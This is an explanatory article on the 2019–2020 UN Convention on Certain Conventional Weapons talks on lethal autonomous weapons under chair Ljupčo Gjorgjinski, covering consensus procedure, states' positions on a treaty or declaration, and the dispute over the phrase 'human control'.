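# State divisions over autonomous weapons in the UN talks chaired by Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, 2019–2020

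## The chair's task and the rules he worked under

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition. Since 2014 they have argued in Geneva over whether such weapons need new rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia, chaired the talks in 2019 and took the chair again in late August 2020.

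The CCW's main text is a framework, and the restrictions on particular weapons are in five separate protocols. The *Report to Congress on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) singles out the one on blinding lasers. States can add protocols, so those that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could in principle get them through a new protocol instead of an entirely new treaty. About 125 countries have joined the convention, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years.

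The 2016 Review Conference turned informal talks into a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every state party, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can take part. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning the technology, taking all proposals into account. It could therefore recommend that states negotiate a treaty, but it could not start negotiating one. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain that states kept the mandate's wording broad on purpose. After three years of talks, states still disagreed about what the problem was and how to address it. The group still meets, and the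 states parties gave it ten days in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Consensus and the chair's powers

The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that the states parties wrote this rule into the terms of that session. Any one state can stop a report, strike a sentence from it or hold up the programme of work. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019), Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns for a treaty and publishes much of the day-to-day record of the talks, calls this an absolute veto over every decision.

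Campaigners regard the consensus rule as the main defect of the CCW, and they point out that governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside it. Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties, but they took part in the CCW talks, probably partly because other states could not outvote them there.

Under such a rule, a chair's powers are mostly preparatory. He proposes the agenda, puts questions to delegations, drafts text and calls informal meetings between the formal ones. He cannot adopt his own drafts, add formal meeting days or widen the mandate, and even his programme of work needs the group's consent.

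The exception is the chair's summary, which the chair issues on his own responsibility. Gjorgjinski's predecessor, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, attached one to the 2018 report. Gjorgjinski's followed on 8 November 2019, as the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). He used it to keep material that had been dropped from the negotiated report. Earlier drafts of that report had warned that biased data in targeting algorithms could amplify social biases, "including gender and racial bias", but the warning was dropped in August 2019. Acheson reports that Ireland and South Africa asked why, since nobody had objected to it, and that their question was dismissed. Gjorgjinski included the same words in his summary as a record of what delegations discussed, without claiming that all of them agreed.

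Acheson sees evidence of a bias towards military powers in how differently Russia was treated. When Russia wanted changes in every paragraph of the draft, the secretariat projected the document on a screen and tracked the edits one by one. The consensus rule partly explains the difference without any bias. Gjorgjinski had two days to get a report adopted. Russia might well have blocked it over its edits, whereas Ireland and South Africa were unlikely to block it over one phrase, though he could still have answered their question.

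### What he inherited

Gjorgjinski was North Macedonia's chargé d'affaires in Geneva, heading its mission in the absence of an ambassador. The states parties named him at their 2018 meeting, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019). They also gave him seven days for the talks, down from the ten Gill had in 2018.

Acheson (2019) writes in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* that Russia "single-handedly" forced the cut in meeting days. UNODA and SIPRI give the number of days but don't name a state as responsible. The charge is plausible, because the states parties also set meeting days by consensus and one state can block a proposal, but it relies on a campaign group's account. Five of the seven days were in March and two in August, so the group had two formal days to settle its report.

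Its main asset was a list of ten "possible guiding principles" from 2018. They lean heavily on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and so does the rest of the dispute. Three of its duties come up constantly:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military advantage.
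- **Precautions** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many states saw these weapon reviews as a good way to keep autonomous weapons lawful. Austria replied that each state conducts the reviews at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build a common standard. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, also warned that functions that rely on machine learning are hard to review at all.

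The Martens clause, which appears in several treaties, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch argued in March 2019 that autonomous weapons would breach the clause. If so, at least some of these weapons would already be unlawful, but the clause names no weapon and sets no test for what the public conscience dictates.

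The GGE agreed in 2019 to drop the word "possible" and to add an eleventh principle, and the states parties endorsed the full list that November. In plain words, the principles are these:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons, LAWS included.
- (b) Humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- (c) The 2019 addition concerns human–machine interaction and belongs with the dispute over human control.
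- (d) States must ensure accountability for these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- (e) States must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, as their existing obligations require.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
- (g) Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
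- (h) States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law.
- (i) Policy should not treat machines as if they were human.
- (j) Nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject, since it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

None of these principles forbids a weapon, and several protect a particular interest. Principle (h), for example, suits Russia and the United States, which argued that autonomous weapons could apply force more precisely. States affirmed the list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so accepting it committed no state to a treaty or to the view that none was needed. This made the principles easy to agree on but limited what a chair could build on them. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the September 2020 session that the principles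 were never meant as an end in themselves.

### First choices and what they cost

Gjorgjinski began by dropping the general debate, in which some forty states had set out their positions at the start of the 2018 session. According to the chair's summary, delegations had asked early in 2019 for a discussion aimed at results, and omitting the debate made the work "interactive, technical and focused". States also had to hold their broad political positions until a suitable agenda item came up. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* first lists the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, as a speaker on the third day, under policy options.

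Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations seeking a ban. In *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots* (2019), she complained that the talks had become more technical and less concerned with values. But she traced the change to 2016, so Gjorgjinski's agenda may have continued it but could not have started it.

He also listed written questions under each agenda item. One was whether autonomy belongs to a weapon system as a whole or to its separate tasks. Another, quoted in Digital Watch's report on the second morning, was whether autonomy in a weapon's critical functions makes it harder for commanders and soldiers to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions. A delegation could not answer such questions just by saying whether it favoured a treaty.

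The questions met resistance within minutes of the opening on 25 March. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) describes a proposal to delete them, because they would take time from substantive discussion, and to shorten the discussion of the human element in the use of force. Other delegations defended both the questions and the time set aside for the human element. Someone suggested a footnote saying that the questions were indicative and not subject to consensus. One delegation rejected that too and wanted the questions moved to a separate "food for thought" paper.

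Digital Watch names no country, but Acheson (2019), in *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, attributes the demand for less time on the human element to Russia, and says that Russia delayed the start by 45 minutes until Gjorgjinski gave way and shortened the item. If the two accounts describe the same intervention, as seems likely, Russia also wanted the questions removed. The questions remained, and the group's final report reproduces them in an annex. They also had some effect, as states generally agreed to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, though Russia disputed in August that autonomy was a key characteristic of LAWS.

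The new agenda item, on the challenges the technology might pose to IHL, was hard for states to refuse because its wording came from the introduction to the guiding principles, which they had already accepted. But the group now had five subjects to cover in seven days, compared with four subjects in ten days in 2018. States again agreed that IHL applies and that humans are responsible for complying with it, but the item did little to narrow their disagreement over whether existing IHL is clear enough.

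Gjorgjinski valued international humanitarian law (IHL) as a shared vocabulary for precise discussion. The drawback was that relying on it weakened the case for including ethics and human rights law in the text. According to Acheson, Russia objected in August to references to any body of international law except IHL.

Gjorgjinski held the informal meetings to make up for the shortage of time. SIPRI counts three days of them, but the published dates show four consultations with delegations, on 15 May, 28 June, 13 August and 19 August. The two in August lasted three hours each, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *GGE on LAWS* (2019) and a separate United Nations (2019) listing, so SIPRI probably counted total meeting time. Gjorgjinski also consulted civil society on 15 August.

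Delegates had a draft to work on in each round. For May he circulated a non-paper, an informal text that commits nobody, which grouped his proposed conclusions under the guiding principles that those conclusions expanded on. The June version offered some of the same points as possible new principles. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further drafts dated 9, 19 and 21 August.

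Wareham (2019), in *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, counted more than 50 states at the consultation on 28 June. Acheson reports that Russia refused to take part in any of the consultations, then arrived at the formal session in August with a long list of changes. The speaking log in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019) is consistent with her account of the August session. On the morning of 20 August, Russia spoke first, and one of its interventions ran for more than 27 minutes. None of the other thirty speakers held the floor for as long as 11 minutes.

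The chair had therefore tested the drafts on many delegations in the informal meetings, but not on the one most likely to object, which raised its objections during the two days reserved for agreement. The session ended at 03:08 on 22 August with an adopted report, which would have been difficult to achieve in two days without existing drafts. On the first of those days, the European Union had praised Gjorgjinski's "innovative approach" in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, as *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019).

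### The calendar, 2019–2020

In November 2019 the states parties chose the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš to chair the 2020 talks (Wareham and Kantack 2020, *Report on Activities*). The pandemic then disrupted the schedule, and the chair changed again before the group could meet. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists a letter about the new chair dated 27 August 2020.

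| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–29 March 2019 | First formal session: three days on the agenda items, then two of informal exchanges, mainly on the chair's summaries of them |
| 15 May 2019 | Informal consultation on the chair's first non-paper |
| 28 June 2019 | Informal consultation on a revised draft |
| 13 and 19 August 2019 | Two three-hour informal consultations |
| 20–21 August 2019 | Second formal session, which runs into the early hours of 22 August and adopts the report |
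| 8 November 2019 | Gjorgjinski issues his summary |
| 13–15 November 2019 | States parties endorse the eleven principles and approve Kārkliņš as the next chair |
| June 2020 | The pandemic forces the cancellation of the first session planned under Kārkliņš |
| Late August 2020 | Gjorgjinski returns as chair |
| 21–25 September 2020 | The GGE meets under Gjorgjinski |
| November 2020 | The pandemic forces the postponement of a second session, planned for 2–6 November |

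## Sorting the positions: a treaty, a political declaration or no new rules

The main camps had formed before Gjorgjinski took the chair. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, described them after a debate in August 2018. A majority of states wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument. A smaller, mostly European group preferred a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force. Russia and the United States rejected both and were willing only to go on talking. The camps changed little over the next two years:

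| States | Preferred outcome, 2019–2020 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Chile | A mandate to negotiate a treaty that secures human control | Machines should not decide over life and death, and existing law does not settle the matter |
| Non-Aligned Movement (joint position) | A treaty with prohibitions and regulations | Unpredictable effects, proliferation, arms races |
| Pakistan | A treaty banning the weapons | They would make it easier to go to war |
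| China | A ban on use, but not on development or production | Doubts about compliance with IHL |
| France, Germany | A political declaration, perhaps followed by a code of conduct | Key concepts are too unsettled for a treaty |
| Portugal | A non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice | States should first work out how existing law applies |
| India | No treaty | Military benefits, and fear of a wider technology gap |
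| United States | No new instrument; national testing, training and weapon reviews | IHL is comprehensive, and autonomy can make attacks more precise |
| Russia | No new rules | IHL needs no adapting, and machines make fewer errors |
| Israel, Australia, United Kingdom | No treaty | Existing law suffices, and the technology has benefits |

### The case for binding law

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile made the most concrete proposal, asking the GGE to recommend that treaty negotiations begin. UNODA lists it as a "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument" on the legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns that LAWS raise. Human Rights Watch quotes the proposal as saying that the instrument would "ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons. The critical functions are selecting and attacking targets. The stated aim, a duty to keep humans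 in control, left open which weapons a treaty would forbid.

Each of the three stressed a different argument. Chile held that existing law could not regulate autonomous weapons and pointed to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used them in war. Austria objected on ethical grounds, and its foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in 2019 that "we cannot allow machines to decide over human life and death". Brazil worried most about accountability.

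Campaigners often cite the number of states that want a ban, which is smaller than the number that want a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) lists 28 states that had called for a ban by November 2018. The 2019 edition adds Jordan, which joined them on 21 August 2019, the last scheduled day of Gjorgjinski's formal session, and Namibia, which followed on 24 October. The total was still 30 in August 2020, when Human Rights Watch published *Stopping Killer Robots*, a survey of 97 countries' positions. At least four of the 30 (Egypt, Ghana, Namibia and Zimbabwe) had not joined the CCW, so they had no part in its decisions.

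Support for some kind of treaty was much wider. Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*, an account of the September 2020 session, counts more than 65 CCW states parties, over half of the membership, behind group statements calling for one. The largest group was the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), which had asked since 2018 for an instrument with both "prohibitions and regulations". Venezuela submitted a new working paper on NAM's behalf five days before the September session, and Iraq spoke at the session for the Arab states parties. Some states that never joined the call for a ban also wanted binding rules. South Africa sought a treaty to regulate the weapons, and in March 2019 Luxembourg proposed one that would oblige states to maintain human control over the use of force.

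The figure of 65 probably overstates how many governments would have voted to start negotiations, because a group statement can cover members that disagree with it. India belongs to the NAM, but in SIPRI's yearbook chapter on the 2020 talks, Laura Bruun groups it with the United States, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. These states argued in September that a treaty would be counterproductive, given the benefits they saw in the weapons. India had also said several times that any solution must not widen the technology gap between states, and it was investing in autonomous weapons itself.

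Pakistan, which in 2013 had been the first state to call for a ban, took the opposite view. In September 2020 it told the GGE that states with such weapons would see a military advantage and, "undeterred by the loss of its soldiers and citizens on the battlefield", would go to war more readily. Delegations had heard a counterargument in 2019, which Gjorgjinski recorded in the chair's summary. It held that if fewer soldiers are in danger, commanders feel less pressure to act at once in self-defence, and a crisis is less likely to escalate. The two arguments could both be true, because Pakistan was talking about the decision to start a war, while the counterargument concerns an incident between forces that already face each other.

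China appears on the list of thirty with an asterisk. It called for a ban in April 2018, then explained that it meant only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Human Rights Watch found this unsurprising, since China is among the states furthest ahead in pursuing such weapons, and noted in August 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its call for a new treaty. The following month China suggested the blinding-lasers protocol as a model. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers but does not mention their development, so it suited China's narrower aim better than the comprehensive ban that Pakistan and the campaigners wanted. China could support a treaty of this kind in the CCW and continue its own programmes. A treaty limited to use would do little to stop an arms race, and preventing one was among the NAM's main reasons for wanting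 new law.

### The political declaration and the Portuguese proposal

France and Germany proposed a political declaration, possibly based on the guiding principles and possibly leading to a code of conduct. Its supporters argued that states had not yet agreed what an autonomous weapon is, which functions are critical or what human control requires. A declaration could record the common ground and leave the harder questions for later. Acheson lists ten other states that seemed to favour the idea in 2018, including Australia, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland. The United Kingdom was "open to further discussing" it.

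Human Rights Watch granted that political declarations have merit but called them insufficient for these weapons. Acheson argued that if states lack the agreement for a treaty, they also lack it for a declaration, because Russia and the United States can block either in a consensus forum. This is true of the GGE, but willing states can issue a declaration without the others, and in September 2019 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and other countries endorsed one outside the CCW. However, the states whose conduct most worried the campaigners had no need to sign it.

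Several governments in this middle group were under pressure at home to go further. Germany's foreign minister called for a ban in September 2018, and two successive coalition agreements committed the government to work towards one, but German diplomats did not support treaty negotiations. The Belgian parliament endorsed a ban in July 2018, and the Dutch parliament asked for a binding instrument in May 2019. France opposed a ban more firmly. Its defence minister, Florence Parly, rejected one in April 2019, but said France would never leave a life-or-death decision to a fully autonomous machine.

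At least part of the apparent drop in opposition to a treaty between the Campaign's 2018 and 2019 lists comes from a stricter test for inclusion. The Campaign listed twelve states as opponents in November 2018 and eight in October 2019, having removed Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden. It described the states on the first list as those that "do not support" negotiating a treaty, and those on the second as having expressed "firm opposition". Human Rights Watch still reported in 2020 that German and Swedish officials had not supported treaty negotiations and that Spain had not supported a ban.

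Portugal made the only new proposal of 2019. It suggested that states compile the international law that already applies to LAWS and identify good practices for following it. The model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which does the same for private military and security companies and creates no new obligations. This would have spelled out the law for states that thought IHL unclear, without imposing new duties on states that thought it sufficient. But a compilation can only restate rules whose meaning states agree on. States agreed that distinction and proportionality apply to LAWS but disagreed on how much human involvement those rules require, so drafting that part of a Portuguese document would have raised the same dispute.

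### Whether existing law is enough

The most detailed argument against new rules is the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the March session. It starts from the point that IHL imposes duties on people and parties to a conflict, and none on machines. A weapon need not be able to judge proportionality, because the commander who activates it must do so. The paper then applies the law to three uses of autonomy:

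- **Hitting a target that a person has chosen.** An operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile, which compares the system's electronic emissions with a stored library and steers itself to the target. The law applies almost exactly as it does to an unguided weapon.
- **Advising a person who chooses the target.** A radar calculates where incoming rockets came from, and a commander decides whether to fire back. Whether the commander may rely on the machine depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information is available and how urgent the decision is.
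- **Choosing targets that nobody knew of at activation.** A commander switches on a system that shoots down incoming projectiles. The United States compares this with anti-tank mines, which a force may lawfully lay without knowing which tank will set them off.

The United States argued that such uses were lawful and that IHL's duty of precaution might even favour them, because a system that picks out enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. It also said that software updates could make a weapon better at avoiding civilians, and that a weapon that tracked its own fire could record where unexploded shells lay.

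Few states disputed that a person may use a guided missile or a radar. States disagreed about machines that choose their own targets, and the examples in the American paper favour the American case because an incoming rocket is never a civilian and a tank is plainly a military object. Recognising whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or trying to surrender depends on surroundings that can change within minutes. In March 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the GGE that combatants could lose the ability to make the "context-specific judgments" that IHL requires, and that this raised the question of new policies, standards or rules. In September 2020 Switzerland and the NAM argued that a user who cannot reasonably foresee what a weapon will do cannot assess the harm it may cause. The American paper accepts that a weapon that attacks erratically would be unlawful,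 and offers rigorous testing as the answer. This is convincing for a system that faces the same kind of target each time, but less so for one that learns or enters unfamiliar surroundings.

Russia also concluded, in *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), that existing restrictions "do not need to be modernized or adapted" to these weapons. It argued that autonomous systems could reduce unintended strikes on civilians by removing mistakes caused by an operator's mental and physical state. Russia also counted the operator's "ethical, religious or moral stance" among the sources of harm. Human Rights Watch (2019) saw the same human quality as a safeguard, because a machine cannot feel compassion and so cannot hold back when a person might. Soldiers have both committed atrocities and refused to commit them, and neither text offers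 evidence on whether their moral views cause more harm than they prevent.

Russia also tried to narrow the discussion to unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work "without any involvement of the operator". That would leave out drones, as Russia said openly, and probably also loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. In a late-night session in August 2019, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report, Russia repeatedly insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, because many existing weapons have it and it is not necessarily a problem. This frustrated other delegations, with some reason, since five months earlier Russia had itself defined LAWS by the absence of an operator. The two positions are consistent only if Russia was referring in August to the partial autonomy of weapons already in service, which it did not want the talks to cover.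 Any instrument based on Russia's definition would have covered weapons that Russia did not expect to exist in the near future.

Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom defended existing law on similar grounds. Israel said that future systems "might ensure better compliance with the laws of armed conflict" than human soldiers. Australia's foreign minister called a ban "premature" in March 2018, and the United Kingdom had described IHL as sufficient since 2013. All three were developing weapons with autonomous functions, which gives them a motive to oppose new rules but does not refute their argument. Acheson answered the charge of prematurity by arguing that a treaty meant to prevent a weapon has to be in place before the weapon exists.

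Brazil replied that LAWS would weaken the idea that people are legally answerable for their choices. The United States pointed to automatic logs, which would record what a weapon did and help investigators. Investigators can use logs to establish the facts of an attack, but not to decide who is to blame when a well-tested system kills civilians and its commander had good reason to trust it. Italy had argued in 2018 that no accountability gap exists as long as responsibility falls on the people who fielded and activated the weapon. That works if a state is willing to hold them responsible for an outcome they could not foresee, which is usually difficult under criminal law. By September 2020 Brazil, Germany and the United States were suggesting that the GGE consider the accountability of designers and developers, so the camps had moved a little closer on this point.

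National weapon reviews were the other main safeguard that opponents of a treaty offered. *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a United States statement to the September session, called them "a good practice". Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the 1977 protocol that makes reviews compulsory. Russia is bound by the protocol but rejected any universal mechanism for reviews. Chile and Switzerland objected that states disclose little about their reviews and that autonomous systems are technically hard to review, and asked states to share more information. Without that information, one government cannot know whether another's review would have stopped an unlawful weapon.

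Supporters of a treaty had weaker replies too. Ayman Sorour of the organisation Protection said in 2018 that states which called existing law sufficient had broken it in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt their assurances, but a state that ignores IHL might ignore a new treaty as well. Human Rights Watch made the better point that states had often created new law on other weapons despite hearing that "existing IHL is adequate". A specific ban gives soldiers and courts a clearer rule than a general principle that each commander must apply case by case.

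The United States acknowledged in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), its statement at the opening of the September session, that "much more work can be done on IHL." Both sides therefore accepted that someone had to work out what the general rules mean for autonomous weapons. They disagreed on whether states should do this together and be bound by the result, or separately, through their own doctrine, training and reviews.

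### The chair's list of options

In his 2019 summary, Gjorgjinski listed the proposals without ranking them. They included a treaty, a political declaration, the Portuguese compilation and no further legal measures. He also recorded calls for a moratorium while states negotiated, for better weapon reviews with a possible annual check through the CCW, and for expert groups to develop the guiding principles further.

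Gjorgjinski used the same word, "some", to introduce the treaty, the declaration, the weapon reviews and the view that no new law was needed. A reader could not tell from this that a treaty had far more support than any alternative, although elsewhere in the document he distinguished between the views of "many" delegations and those of "a few". Omitting the difference in support suited a consensus forum and gave Russia and the United States less to object to. It also left the majority without an official record of its size, and campaign groups as the main source for the numbers.

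Gjorgjinski also wrote that "it was noted that the policy options are not mutually exclusive", without saying who had noted it or whether others agreed. This was true of the middle options, because states could improve weapon reviews and compile existing law whatever else they did, and a declaration could precede a treaty. Luxembourg recommended a declaration in 2018 as "a first step, and not an end in itself", then asked for binding rules in 2019. But a state cannot negotiate a treaty while holding that no further legal measures are needed.

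There were so few meeting days that work on a declaration would have taken time from work on a treaty, and Human Rights Watch thought that some of the softer measures would be more productive once a treaty was in place. Russia and the United States had rejected both a declaration and a treaty in 2018, so a declaration did not offer a compromise with them either. Supporters of a declaration also sided with opponents of any new law on whether to start negotiating a treaty. When Austria, Chile and Costa Rica argued in September 2020 that it was time to do so, France, Japan and the Netherlands opposed them alongside India, Israel and the United States, Bruun reports. Russia did not attend.

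Some of these positions later changed. In November 2025 France, Germany and Portugal joined Austria, Brazil, Chile and Pakistan in a declaration that they were ready to move towards negotiations, made in a working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counts 70 CCW states parties in favour, a majority. In 2024 Russia (2024) and the United States still argued that existing IHL provides the rules, and Australia still opposed treaty negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024).

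Gjorgjinski wrote that states would have to define the type and degree of human responsibility, judgement or control that an instrument required, whatever form it took. They might demand direct human control and allow specific exceptions, or demand "meaningful" control and prohibit specific weapons. The GGE could work on this definition before choosing among a treaty, a declaration and a compilation of existing law.

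## Finding words for the human role: the dispute over "human control"

States agreed that people must stay responsible for the use of force, but disagreed about what a person must be able to do once a weapon is switched on. They argued about this mostly by debating whether the GGE's texts should use the phrase "human control". Campaigners and most states wanted it included, often as "meaningful human control", while the United States and a few others wanted it kept out.

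### What meaningful control would require

States have never agreed on a definition of "human control." Supporters broadly meant that a person must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what an attack will do, and must be able to limit or stop it. In a 2021 report written with a Harvard Law School clinic, Human Rights Watch grouped the requirements states had put forward. Some concern the people in charge, who must know how the weapon works, what it might treat as a target and what is happening around it. Others concern the machine, which must behave predictably, pass information to its operator and let the operator step in after activation. The rest limit how long the weapon may run, over what area and against which targets.

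According to a working paper by the ICRC (2019), even supervising a weapon requires an operator to have awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical controls for doing so. An off switch is of little use if any of these is missing.

The phrase mattered because a duty to keep meaningful human control over every use of force would ban any weapon that makes such control impossible. At the June 2019 consultation, Wareham asked for a treaty that would require meaningful human control "and thereby prohibit fully autonomous weapons". A government that opposed a ban had reason to resist the phrase even in a non-binding report, since treaty supporters could later cite it as agreed language.

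The scope of such a ban would depend on what counts as control. The United Nations report on the 2018 session describes an anti-tank artillery weapon that delegations examined. The crew chooses a target area, and the warhead releases two munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. Each munition attacks if it finds a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call it off after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

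The crew has control if that means confining a weapon to a small area for a short time, but not if it means being able to stop the attack. Nobody can recall an ordinary shell either, so the ability to intervene cannot be the only test unless states also want to outlaw much of their existing artillery.

States also differed over what people should control. In September 2020 Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force, while most delegations that addressed the point referred to weapons systems. Human Rights Watch prefers "use of force", because a rule about conduct would not depend on predicting future technology and would also apply to policing.

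### The rival terms

By 2018 delegations were using so many expressions for the human role that Gill, then the chair, arranged the terms in columns for them to combine. The four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (from "meaningful" to "minimum indispensable extent of") and eight nouns (including "control", "judgment", "supervision" and "involvement") could form 192 different phrases.

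The United States preferred "human judgement". The term comes from a Pentagon directive, which requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the United States and Australia criticised "control" as open to different and even contradictory interpretations. The artillery example supports their criticism, but "appropriate levels" is no more precise. The two words differ more in timing. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no power over it afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that the commander keeps some power after launch. Wareham preferred "control" because it covers "both judgment and actions".

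Some delegations also doubted that human control would solve the problem. They pointed out that interactions between people and machines could cause difficulties even when a human had full control. For example, an operator who makes every decision may still trust a faulty sensor.

Australia proposed a "system of control", meaning all the procedures by which its armed forces direct a weapon, from design and training through to use. Control in this sense belongs to the whole military organisation, and no particular person needs to have it at the moment of attack. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for the British group Article 36, Richard Moyes criticises the Australian and British papers for folding the issue into bureaucratic mechanisms that leave the central questions unanswered. A state could follow every procedure and still field a weapon whose targets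 nobody can foresee. But Australia was right to include design, because an operator cannot control a weapon built without the means to do so.

The United Kingdom favoured "human–machine teaming", in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. When experts discussed teaming in 2018, delegations asked whether the concept added anything to those of control, supervision or judgement.

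Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg looked for a compromise in a "food for thought" paper dated 28 March 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin list the alternatives that these three states and the United Kingdom offered in their papers and statements: human responsibility, intervention, supervision, involvement and authority, and the "type and degree of human–machine interaction". These terms have different meanings. A court can hold a commander responsible after an attack, but intervention requires a working link to the weapon while the attack is under way. A state that accepted "responsibility" instead of "intervention" would therefore take on a weaker duty.

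Austria, Brazil and Mexico complained that the discussion neglected ethics. They argued that a person must, for moral reasons, take part directly in decisions to use force, whatever the law requires. Better sensors or software could not meet this objection. Sri Lanka made the same argument in September 2020, when it asked whether a machine should decide on a person's life "irrespective of how precise the target may be".

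### The phrase in the drafts of 2019

Reaching Critical Will lists Gjorgjinski's successive drafts under the dates 19 May, 19 June, and 9, 19 and 21 August. Delegates discussed the first draft on 15 May, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to CCW informal consultation, 15 May* (2019) dates it 7 May, so the 19 May date is probably wrong or belongs to a later version.

On 19 August, the day before the formal session, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a member of the Campaign, complained that the current draft did not mention "human control" in any form (ICRAC 2019). It probably meant the draft of 9 August, since Gjorgjinski tabled a new one on the night of 19 August.

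The new draft did use the phrase, and Acheson reports that under it the GGE would work over the next two years towards common understandings of human control. The following day, in *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, Wareham welcomed the "new reference to human control in paragraph 24(d)" and said that more than a dozen states had stressed the subject that day. In a statement published by the EEAS, the European Union also called for common understandings on "elements of human control".

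Because paragraph 24(d) was a recommendation, it made human control a topic for study without committing states to the concept. The phrase was probably easiest to accept there, but states still did not agree to it. On 20 August Russia tried to delete every reference to human control, and the report the group adopted two nights later does not contain "human control" as a stand-alone phrase. The report uses "human–machine interaction" as the general term and leaves open which "elements of control and judgement" make up the human element.

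Acheson wrote after the session that the term had disappeared early from the draft and was "never reinserted". This conflicts with paragraph 24(d), which Acheson had described in a report the day before, unless the remark refers only to the draft's conclusions or to the new guiding principle.

Accounts also differ on who had the phrase removed. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that it was removed "at the insistence of the US delegation". Acheson also names France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and says that all four states objected to any reference to human control. Both accounts can be right, because the talks worked by consensus, so a US objection alone was enough to remove the phrase.

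France's inclusion on Acheson's list is surprising. The political declaration that France and Germany favoured in 2018 would have affirmed "the necessity of human control", and in April 2019 Parly, the French defence minister, had spoken against machines that "escape any form of human control". According to Human Rights Watch, French diplomats were using the term again in September 2020. They may have objected less to the idea than to putting an undefined term in an agreed text. Acheson argues that all four governments were protecting their weapons programmes. The week before, the United Kingdom had invited proposals for autonomous military systems that could operate "in challenging environments". That invitation gives the British a motive, but it does not explain why France changed its language twice.

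Brazil and Costa Rica protested at the removal, and Acheson reports that Austria, Chile, Ecuador and South Africa also tried to restore the phrase. In the early hours of 22 August, the American delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Germany replied that they expected it to be a main subject in 2020. The United States had conceded very little, since it could join such a discussion and still reject the term.

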